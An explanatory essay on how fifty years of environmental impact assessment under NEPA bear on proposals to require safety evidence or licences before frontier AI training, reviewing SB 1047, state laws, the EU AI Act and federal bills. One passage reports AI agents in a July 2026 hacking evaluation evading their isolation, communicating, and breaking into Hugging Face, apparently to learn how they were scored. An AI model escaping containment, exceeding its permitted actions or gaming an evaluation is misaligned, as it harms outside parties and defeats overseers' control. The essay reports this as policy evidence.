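# What environmental impact assessment teaches about requiring safety evidence before a frontier model is trained

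## Environmental impact statements and the decision to train a model

Environmental impact assessment is the practice of forecasting a project's effects on its surroundings, in writing, before the project goes ahead. It became a legal duty in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. NEPA requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement (EIS), a detailed forecast of effects and alternatives, before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment.

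Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would place a comparable duty on developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A developer would have to give a regulator evidence of safety before training starts, when there is no model to examine. An agency writing an EIS for a dam also has to forecast the effects of something that does not yet exist, and governments have more than fifty years of experience with such forecasts.

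Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, trace NEPA to a recognition in the late 1960s that the government was causing some of the country's significant environmental problems. The agencies that built dams, highways and power plants had missions that gave them no reason to count the damage. Daniels, Follett and Salzman (2021), in *Reconsidering NEPA*, found that the Nixon White House saw the act mainly as a law creating an advisory council, and that the Senate's report hardly mentioned the clause requiring detailed statements of environmental impact. NEPA has since become the model for similar laws in more than 180 jurisdictions. These laws differ a great deal, and Ortolano and Shepherd already saw enormous variation in scope and quality when only a little over 40 countries had such programmes.

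### What the act requires

The current text of the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists what an EIS must cover. The agency must describe the reasonably foreseeable effects of the action, the harms that would be unavoidable if the action went ahead, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. It must also weigh short-term use against long-term productivity and identify any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

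Under the act, effects count only if they are "reasonably foreseeable". When deciding how deep a review to carry out, an agency need not commission new research unless that research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the cost and time are not unreasonable. The law also defines a "proposal" as an action at the stage when the agency has a goal, is actively preparing to choose a means of reaching it, and "can meaningfully evaluate its effects". A critic of requiring safety evidence before training could use that last condition to argue that the effects of an untrained model cannot be meaningfully evaluated.

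### One dam, from proposal to decision

Chimney Hollow, a reservoir west of Loveland, Colorado, is an example of the procedure in practice. According to CPR News' *Uranium discovered in newly built Colorado dam pauses $600 million project* (2025), its dam was to be the largest built in the United States in more than two decades, and the reservoir would eventually serve over a million people. The builder, Northern Water, is a regional water district, not a federal body.

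The district already had one project on the Colorado River, Windy Gap, which dates from 1985. Its planners had expected to divert an average of 56,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department's water agency, explained in its *Record of Decision Windy Gap Firming Project Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2014) that the amount the district could guarantee every year was zero. A new 90,000 acre-foot reservoir would store the water, but to fill it the district needed the tunnels and pipes of a neighbouring federal project that Reclamation controls. Reclamation therefore had to approve a contract of up to 40 years to use spare capacity and a permit to connect the reservoir, and those two approvals brought the dam under NEPA.

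An agency begins by screening the proposed action, following steps laid out in *The NEPA Process* (2026), a flowchart from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the act. The agency first asks whether NEPA applies, then whether the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a category of actions it has already judged to be normally harmless. It next asks whether it can rely on an assessment it has already completed and, if not, whether the action would cause reasonably foreseeable significant effects. Most federal actions go no further than a categorical exclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025).

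An agency that expects no significant effects, or is unsure, writes an environmental assessment, a shorter document of at most 75 pages, excluding appendices. The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or to a full EIS. Reclamation prepared an EIS for Chimney Hollow.

Reclamation published its notice of intent in September 2003 and asked the public what the study should cover. It received about 160 written submissions. Working with the Army Corps of Engineers, it narrowed more than 170 alternatives to four schemes, plus the option of approving none. The draft statement appeared in August 2008. Reclamation extended the comment period from 60 days to 122 and received 1,150 letters, forms and statements, most of them from individuals.

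The final statement followed in late 2011 and made fairly precise forecasts. In an average year, the chosen scheme would divert about six percent more water from the river than no action would. Flows strong enough to flush sediment from the channel would occur on 20 days a year instead of 23. Commenters still objected to some of the methods, including the model for two of the reservoirs, which produced only annual averages of water quality. Reclamation answered that the model was well established, that a new one would cost too much and take too long, and that further work on mitigation would be more productive.

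The decision came in December 2014, eleven years after the notice. Reclamation approved the reservoir and made a list of mitigation measures binding on the district. It had to name the environmentally preferable option, and it named two, Chimney Hollow and no action. Interior Department rules left it free to choose neither. (Agencies have loosened the procedure since then, and several now treat the draft statement as optional, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.)

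Construction finished in July 2026 and cost $592 million, according to Northern Water's *Chimney Hollow Reaches Final Completion* (2026), but the reservoir is still nearly empty. The granite in the dam, which came from a quarry on the site, contains traces of uranium that leach into water. Northern Water's *Chimney Hollow Water Quality* reports that engineers ran 33 standard tests on the quarry rock during design, looking for 20 metals, but uranium was not among them. High readings first appeared in May 2023 after heavy rain, and the district did not trace them to the rock until early 2025. It considers the problem manageable. The tests were for the engineering design, so the episode doesn't show whether the EIS was adequate. But tests find only what someone thought to look for, and people who test AI models face the same difficulty.

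### Procedural duties and substantive standards

NEPA required Reclamation to study and disclose the dam's effects, but not to avoid them. This kind of requirement is called a procedural duty. Courts enforce it by asking whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". A substantive standard, by contrast, is a test that the project itself must pass to go ahead.

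The Tellico Dam in Tennessee faced both. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, began building it in 1967. Local citizens and conservation groups sued under NEPA, and a court stopped the work until TVA produced an adequate EIS. In late 1973 the court accepted the statement and lifted its order, so NEPA no longer prevented TVA from flooding the valley.

A few months earlier, however, a zoologist had found an unknown three-inch fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. That December Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardise a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. The government listed the snail darter in 1975. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *TVA v. Hill* that the dam could not open, although it was nearly finished and TVA had spent tens of millions of dollars on it.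 A better impact statement would not have helped, because the objection was to the dam itself. Congress exempted Tellico from the law the following year, which shows that even a substantive standard depends on the legislature's willingness to keep it.

The distinction matters for AI because "evidence before training" could mean either. A law might let training begin once the developer has filed its evidence and the regulator has checked that the file is complete. Or it might require the regulator to refuse permission unless the evidence shows that the risk is acceptably low. Experience with NEPA bears most directly on a filing duty, so it is a less reliable guide to how a power of refusal would work.

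### Why NEPA does not reach a private training run

NEPA covers a private project only if it involves a federal decision, usually about a permit or funding. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a proposed ski resort on national forest land needed a Forest Service permit. The permit was a "major Federal action", so an EIS had to come first. The statute expressly excludes non-federal actions with no or minimal federal funding.

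A company that trains a model with its own money, on chips it owns or rents, needs no federal permit for the training, so NEPA does not apply. The data centre might need one, for instance to fill a wetland. The review would then cover the effects of the building on the wetland and the rest of its surroundings, but not what the model might do.

A licensing law would need its own trigger, such as an amount of computation above which a developer must apply. It would have to define which harms count, since NEPA is about the environment. It would also have to specify who writes the evidence. Congress allows a project's sponsor to draft the EIS under an agency's supervision if the agency evaluates it independently and takes responsibility for its contents. The developer of a frontier model would hold most of the relevant knowledge and would presumably draft the evidence too. It is less clear whether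 a regulator could evaluate that evidence independently.

### How developers make a frontier model

A training run is the computation that produces a model, and it has two parts. In the main run, software shows the model an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Later training shapes how the model behaves. The table shows where these two parts fall among the other stages.

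| Stage | What the developer does | What a regulator could examine afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses the model's size, its data and the amount of computation | Plans, and the record of earlier models |
| Small trial runs | Trains much smaller models to compare designs and predict how the large one will perform | The small models and the predictions |
| Main run | Trains the full-size model, often for weeks or months | A raw model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions |
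| Later training | Trains the model on example answers, on ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results | A model close to the one that people will use |
| Testing | Measures what the model can do and what it tends to do, and tries to provoke harmful behaviour | Test results |
| Internal use | Lets staff use the model, for example to write code | Records of its behaviour in real work |
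| Release | Sells access to the model or publishes its weights | Reports from users and outside researchers |

A pre-training licence, or permission to start a training run, would be required after the small trial runs and before the main run. This is the nearest counterpart to an EIS, which comes before construction. A pre-deployment approval would be required after training and before release. A stricter law could require that approval before internal use, since a model can affect the world as soon as the company's own staff use it.

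Real development is less orderly than the table. Developers test interim copies of a model during the main run. They often make a new product by giving an existing model more of the later training, without a new main run. It is easy to tell when construction of a dam begins, but a law on AI would have to specify which computation counts as the start of training.

In either place, the evidence might take the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An EIS sets out effects and compares alternatives, and the agency can complete it without concluding that the project is safe, whereas whoever writes a safety case has to defend a particular claim. For a finished model, the claim might be that it cannot give a novice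 serious help in making a biological weapon. The developer might argue that the model fails at the necessary steps even with its safeguards switched off, and cite test results as evidence. Before training there are no such results, so the developer would have to argue from the plan, the small trial models, earlier models of the same kind, and its own promises about when it would stop.

### Four views of the proposal

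Supporters of a pre-training licence think this much evidence is worth demanding. They want it before the run because once the model exists, somebody can steal or misuse it.

Some critics expect that the requirement would generate paperwork but barely change the models. Developers would learn what sort of document satisfies the regulator, and consultants would help them write it. Other critics fear that opponents would challenge each licence in court, and that developers would lose months or years defending the adequacy of their forecasts.

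Others accept the aim but disagree with the timing. They would require a modest amount of evidence before the training run and more as the model develops, and they would continue monitoring after approval. How much evidence to require at the outset depends on how much anyone can foresee about a model that does not yet exist, and the four camps disagree about that.

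## The case for requiring safety evidence before training

Supporters of a pre-training licence think a rule that begins at release starts too late, because a model can be dangerous before its developer sells access to it or publishes its weights. A thief can copy the model, the company's own staff can use it, and testers can lose control of it. By the time of release, the developer has also spent most of the money, which makes it harder for anyone to block the release.

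### Harm before release

A model's weights are computer files, so anyone who copies them has the whole model and can remove many of its safeguards with a little further training. No regulator can be sure of getting every copy back. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses theft as a reason to act before training. Governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it or even released it, which Belfield calls "untenable" when someone could steal the model or use it to do serious harm. According to Belfield, no company in 2024 had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee. A developer must decide how well to guard the weights before it has test results, because the interim copies it saves during training are also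 worth stealing.

Internal use is harder for outsiders to see. *Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024), a plan for licensing frontier models, lists internal use as the first obstacle to such a scheme. A company waiting for permission to sell a model may quietly use it in the meantime. A model that writes software or does research well could be very valuable to its maker even without customers. Salvador therefore wants regulation to start early in development, even if the main decision comes at release.

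In July 2026, a test meant to find out how dangerous AI systems were harmed an outside company. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, when a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but that they had found a way to communicate and several hundred had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

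Members of Congress reacted quickly. A House bill unveiled by 23 July would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders for more examination of models "before they are deployed, both internally and externally", in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

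A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the break-in. The incident is weaker evidence for a rule that applies before training, because a regulator could have stepped in between training and the test. Supporters reasonably reply that an approval after training would rest on test results, and in this case the test itself was dangerous. Somebody has to judge beforehand whether the test environment can contain a model whose abilities nobody has measured. Developers also test interim copies during the main training run, so they need that environment ready before the run begins. For a similar reason, American drug law requires laboratory and animal evidence before a company first gives a new drug to human volunteers, usually years before any sale.

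### Money already spent

The most anyone had spent on a training run by 2017 was about $600,000, according to Salvador. By 2024 the most capable models cost over $100 million each, and Salvador expected a billion-dollar run by 2027 if the trend held. Belfield expected costs to reach tens of billions.

Spending on this scale changes the decision that a regulator faces, even if the regulator is careful and honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run costs $1 billion, that the finished model would bring benefits worth $1.5 billion, and that the expected harm to other people is $0.8 billion. Before the run, the regulator should refuse:

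1.5 − 1.0 − 0.8 = −0.3

Going ahead would leave society $0.3 billion worse off. After the run, the $1 billion has gone whatever the regulator decides, so only the benefits and the harm count:

1.5 − 0.8 = +0.7

Now the regulator should approve. The estimated harm is the same in both cases and nobody has behaved recklessly, so the answer differs only because of when the decision is made.

Political pressure has the same effect. Investors want a return, customers have made plans, and officials may worry about a foreign competitor. TVA had nearly finished building the Tellico Dam when Congress exempted it. To avoid this pressure, environmental law requires the study before the agency commits itself. In 1973 a federal appeals court extended the idea to a whole technology when it ordered an early impact statement for the breeder reactor programme. A developer might also prefer an early answer,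 since a refusal at the planning stage costs far less than one after the training run.

The arithmetic depends on the regulator estimating harm as accurately before the run as after it. Tests on the finished model might show that the harm is nearer to $0.1 billion, in which case the early refusal would have blocked a useful product. If they showed instead that it is $5 billion, a regulator with the power to refuse release could still prevent whatever part of the harm depends on release. So the argument from money works only if evidence gathered before the run provides at least some information about the model. The argument from theft requires less, because a regulator can inspect a developer's security without predicting anything about the model.

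### What supporters have asked for

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early version of the case. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper argues that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, that developers cannot reliably prevent people with access to a model from misusing it, and that models spread quickly. It therefore defines a frontier model as one that *could* have dangerous capabilities, and many of the precautions it recommends apply before anyone knows whether the model has them.

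They were cautious about timing. They discussed licensing "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models, and their minimum standards mostly concern finished models. They included risk assessment before training in a further list of stricter measures that they thought frontier models would probably warrant, and described such practices as "nascent".

Belfield proposes requirements that governments could tighten in steps as models become more capable. The first step requires a company to tell the government that it is planning a frontier training run. The next requires it to submit a risk assessment, which might take the form of a safety case for the training run, with evidence about the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. Outside assessors could review it. At the final step, the regulator must approve the run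 in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. If the regulator cannot be assured that the risks are low enough, the run should not happen.

Requiring notice, a risk assessment or preapproval would each change the developer's legal position. The first two are procedural duties, and only preapproval is a substantive standard. The United States briefly required notice, the least demanding of the three. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report planned training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

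Belfield thinks the burden would be small. Only a few companies can afford frontier runs, they do them once or twice a year, and they already assess risk as part of their planning. A government could enforce the scheme by letting only compliant companies accumulate the necessary chips. This reasoning explicitly assumes that capability will keep coming mainly from more computation. A licence tied only to the main run would miss dangerous capabilities that a company added later through cheaper training.

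Salvador gives the most detailed account of how a licence would work, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer would have to apply for a "Training Authorization" before training any model whose planned computation exceeds a large threshold. The application would describe the model, give a timetable for the run, and estimate how the model's capabilities will progress. The regulator would also verify that agreed safety and security measures are in place.

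The regulator then monitors the run. During the run, the developer and the regulator write a list of conditions that the finished model must meet and a plan of experiments to test each one. After training, the developer performs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating how the developer may deploy it and what the developer must keep doing to maintain safety. Salvador also suggests estimating capabilities at checkpoints during training, partly to learn how predictable progress is.

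By Salvador's count, American commercial flying had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, but this is mainly a record of testing aircraft that already exist. Salvador's other example, the drug disaster of 1937, also concerns a finished product. An American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Both examples support requiring independent evidence before release. The case for requiring authorization before training rests on the risks of theft, internal use and dangerous tests, and flight certification offers little guidance on these.

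Much of the evidence Salvador and Belfield would require concerns things that already exist when a developer applies for a licence. A regulator can try to break into the data centre, inspect the isolated test environment, interview the security staff, and practise a shutdown on an earlier model. The capability estimate is a forecast, but it can be useful without being precise. A developer that predicts a modest improvement and finds a large one at a checkpoint has learned that its forecasts are unreliable, and a licence could require it to pause at that point. The estimate would help determine when to pause training, but it would not prove that the model will be safe.

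By the summer of 2026, some people in the industry were asking for more than safety evidence. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean control over when anyone develops models above a given level of capability, and suggests that the United States might start domestically. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers hold it back at signs of trouble, by choice or because the law makes them. A government that wanted to set the pace would need some power over training, and requiring a licence is one way to get it.

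### California's attempt

California came closer than any other American state to requiring safety evidence before training. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others of similar ability. It required developers to decide, "before initiating training", whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included help with weapons capable of mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

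The text allowed a developer to make the determination without testing anything if the planned model would perform no better than one that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had a positive determination. The developer then had to certify its reasons to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

The determination worked like NEPA's finding of no significant impact. A developer that could make it escaped most of the bill's other duties. Otherwise, the developer could still train the model, but first had to secure it, prepare a way to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The state office had no power to refuse. The determination would have been hardest to make for a model stronger than any before it, so the protocol would have mattered most for the models that worried the bill's supporters.

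Amendments renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and later removed it. The text the legislature passed in August 2024 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Its duties applied "before beginning to initially train a covered model", and every covered developer now needed the protocol. The protocol had to describe procedures for taking "reasonable care to avoid producing" a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It also had to set out tests and the conditions for a full shutdown. The developer would publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General.

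The final bill therefore required less prediction than the first. Before training, the developer still had to state what it would do, but it no longer had to state what the model would be unable to do. After training, it had to assess the model before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, and it could do neither if the risk was unreasonable. The Attorney General could sue over violations, but nobody had to approve a training run in advance.

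Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its scope, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to be based on empirical study of how AI systems were developing. He did not argue that evidence before training was meaningless, so the veto is weak evidence about whether the bill's protocol would have worked.

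The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills had turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a wider change. OpenAI had once openly supported licences for powerful models, but federal officials later worried more about overregulation, and agreement formed around having developers write and publish safety frameworks.

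### The law in December 2026

Three states now have laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report when they release a new model. The framework must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, and the developer must send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's emergency office. These rules partly address the argument that a model can cause harm before release, but they do so only by requiring disclosure.

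New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. All three laws apply to the company continuously, so a developer might write its framework before a particular run. But none requires a safety case for the run or gives an official the power to stop it.

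The European Union's rules apply a little closer to the start of training. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computation well ahead, so the notice can be due before training ends. However, the provider has to show only that the model meets the threshold, not that it is safe.

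Evidence about safety comes later. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to adopt a safety framework, to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market, and to run lighter tests at set points during development. The Commission can make a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not license models in advance. METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide to the new rules, quotes the AI Act's exception for models in "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. On its face, the exception exempts a model that a company keeps for its own research.

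The federal government has no equivalent statute, but it has begun to clear releases in practice. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then opened it more widely after the administration gave what Axios called "the green light" in July 2026. The government intervened at release, after the model had been trained.

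An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would have put a formal barrier at the same point. It would have kept an advanced system out of interstate commerce until the system met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Testers would try to provoke failures, examine the training data and weights, and bring in outside evaluators. One of the bill's stated purposes is that regulators should decide "on the basis of empirical testing", which in practice means waiting until the system has been trained.

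*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals that were before Congress by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for the checking. An earlier text of the FRONTIER Act, from July, did cover training. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training by emergency order, according to *The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. The developer would not have had to justify the training run beforehand.

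The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest of the three. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. That would cover models used inside the company, but the evaluators would still have to run the tests safely.

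One clause in the draft could apply to training. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Commerce Department's AI centre make companies specify and respect limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. A limit on computation would apply before a training run started. To comply with a limit on capability growth, the developer would have to predict the run's results, which is much the same forecast that a licence would require. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

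*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much stricter. According to their summary, it would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and review processes for "safe and secure development and deployment". Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison.

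Accounts differ on what would follow the pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story (Cappelletti, 2026), describes federal approval before deployment. The sponsors' summary also mentions development, but leaves open whether a company would need permission for each training run. In either case, a company planning a large run would have to judge in advance whether the result would be illegal, because the permanent ban defines prohibited systems by what they can do.

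The table compares the main instruments. Both versions of SB 1047 required written safety evidence before training began, but neither required developers to get a licence. The bills that would let a regulator withhold approval mostly apply that power once the model exists.

| Instrument | Moment | Evidence demanded | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first text (2024) | Before training | Determination that the developer can exclude hazardous capabilities, or else a safety protocol | None over training |
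| SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | Before training, then before wider use or release | Safety protocol, then an assessment of the finished model | No licence; Attorney General could sue |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Continuous, and at release | Published framework, release report, summaries of risk from internal use | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Continuous, and after incidents | Published framework, incident reports | None |
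| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Continuous, with yearly audits from 2028 | Published framework, independent audit | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Notice when the developer meets or foresees the threshold; report before marketing | Notice of computation, then tests and a model report | No licence; Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025 bill) | Before marketing | Results of a federal testing programme | Yes, over marketing |
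| MONITOR Act (bill) | Before release | Evaluation by independent organisations | Yes, over release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | During development and deployment | Evaluation by independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before internal or external deployment | Government tests against federal standards | Yes, over release; possible limits on development |
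| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | During development, and before deployment | Whatever the new agency's rules require | Ban and pause on development, then approval |

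## The objection that assessment produces documents and not safety

Most of the instruments in that table require a developer to write a document, such as a framework, protocol or report. Since the early 1970s, critics of impact assessment have argued that an agency can write a thorough account of the harm a project will do and then build it as planned. If they are right about dams and highways, an AI developer might satisfy a pre-training licence by documenting a model's risks and then training it as planned.

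### The early critics

Joseph Sax, a law professor at the University of Michigan, had drafted that state's law letting citizens sue to protect the environment. In *The (Unhappy) Truth About NEPA* (1973), he wrote that he knew of no solid evidence that making officials explain themselves improved their decisions. He called faith in procedural reform "about nine parts myth and one part coconut oil". He thought simpler facts would predict what an agency did, such as that experts rarely undermine the employer who hired them and that a legislature's real policy is whatever it pays for. On this view, an agency required to assess its dams would write more about them but would keep building them as long as it had the budget.

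In *The Environmental-Impact Statement vs. the Real World* (1977), Eugene Bardach and Lucian Pugliaresi argued that fear of hostile readers made officials write defensively. Officials listed every effect that anyone might later accuse them of missing, but gave little idea of which effects were likely or important. Candid statements were risky because opponents could quote them in court.

Sally Fairfax, a scholar of forest policy, thought the damage went further. In *A Disaster in the Environmental Movement* (*Science*, 1978), she argued that environmental groups had begun to question agencies' powers before NEPA, but afterwards spent their lawyers' time on whether impact statements were complete.

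People who wanted the law to succeed saw the same danger. Anderson (1973), in *NEPA and Federal Decision Making*, counted 149 lawsuits under the act in about three years and found that most of the courts' interpretations concerned the one clause that requires impact statements. Anderson warned that "an archive of disregarded assessments" might satisfy that clause and still fail the act as a whole. Andrews (1976), in *NEPA in Practice*, found that agencies had focused almost entirely on the procedure for preparing statements, although the Senate committee behind the act had wanted it to set out national values and goals.

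Critics point first to NEPA's rule that the agency proposing an action is responsible for the impact statement. Its staff know that opponents will search the statement for omissions and that a judge may read it, so they have good reason to mention every subject but commit themselves on few. Suppose a biologist expects a new road to reduce a frog population by 40 percent. If the staff publish that figure, a rival expert can attack it before construction and a field survey can check it afterwards. If they write only that the road "may adversely affect amphibians", nobody can show that they were wrong. Surveys that Ortolano and Shepherd cite found many predictions too vague to validate.

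Defensive writing would matter less if a really bad forecast could stop a project. For about a decade it was unclear whether it could.

### What the Supreme Court left to the agencies

NEPA opens with a declaration of national environmental policy, and in the 1970s several appeals courts suggested that judges could overturn a decision that plainly gave too little weight to that policy. Others doubted that the declaration had any legal force. The law review article *NEPA at 21* cites Theodore Lowi, a Cornell professor of government, who concluded early on that despite the act's lofty sentiments, "there is no law to be found anywhere in the act".

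The Supreme Court took up the question in a dispute over a plan by the federal housing department, HUD, to support a block of 160 low-income flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Opponents, including a nearby private school, objected that the plan would concentrate too many poor households in one area, which they presented as an environmental harm. An appeals court ordered HUD to study other sites. HUD did so and acknowledged the concern, but it kept the original site because moving would delay the housing by two years or more. The appeals court then ruled that HUD should have given the environmental factors "determinative weight".

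In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in a short unsigned opinion. The Court held that once an agency has followed the procedure, a judge may only make sure that it considered the environmental consequences. The agency decides how much weight to give them. Justice Thurgood Marshall, the only dissenter, thought the question too difficult to settle without full argument.

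*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a 1989 case about a proposed ski resort, settled the question. The Forest Service's study predicted that the resort would cause the valley to lose about 15 percent of its mule deer, while the state's wildlife agency expected a loss of half. An appeals court wanted the Forest Service to complete a worst-case analysis and a detailed plan for reducing the harm before it issued the permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that NEPA requires an agency to discuss mitigation but not to adopt any. The Court added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd, provided it had followed the procedure and judged that the benefits of skiing justified the loss.

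Oliver Houck, an environmental lawyer at Tulane University, calls the decision "the neutering of NEPA" in *Arbitrary and Capricious* (Houck, 2020) and argues that the Court turned passing remarks from earlier cases into dogma. In an earlier review, *Is That All?*, he described NEPA as both the most successful environmental law in the world and the most disappointing. Other countries quickly copied it, but in the United States the agencies that wanted to build things were still judging their own plans.

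If Congress copied NEPA for AI, a developer could accurately predict in its application that a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and then legally train it. Few supporters of a licence intend this, but a duty to file predictions would allow it unless the law also specified which predictions rule out training.

### What the work of writing can change

The Court in Methow Valley also thought NEPA's procedures were "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". Defenders of assessment rest their case on this prediction about agencies' behaviour. Unlike the legal question, whether it is true depends on evidence.

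Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who had helped devise the EIS, conceded early that the act could not compel anyone to carry out the policy it declared. In *The National Environmental Policy Act: Retrospect and Prospect* (1976), he argued that it had nonetheless changed how federal agencies made decisions, because they now had to plan with an impact statement in mind. Miller, Anderson and Liroff (1976), in *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policy Making*, described this as the act's original purpose. Congress had hoped to bring environmental considerations into the earliest and highest levels of policy, well before anyone drew up a particular project.

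The lawyer Michael Gerrard makes the most practical version of the reply. In *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* (2009), he writes that complete and handsome documents are only a means to better decisions. Much of the improvement happens before anyone publishes a statement. Engineers who know they will have to describe a road through a marsh may move the road, and the published statement then describes a route that avoids the marsh. A reader who looks only for changes between the draft and final statements will miss this.

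Mitigated findings of no significant impact work in a similar way. A full EIS is slow and expensive, and an agency can avoid one by reducing a project's expected effects. It might shrink a car park, avoid the nesting season or promise to replace a wetland, and then conclude that the remaining effects are not significant. In the 1990s, by the government's own estimate, agencies wrote roughly 50,000 short assessments a year and only about 500 full statements, so they had many opportunities to do this. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen, in *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), considered these findings one of the act's most important effects, but also saw a weakness in letting an agency skip the full study because of a promise that often nobody checks.

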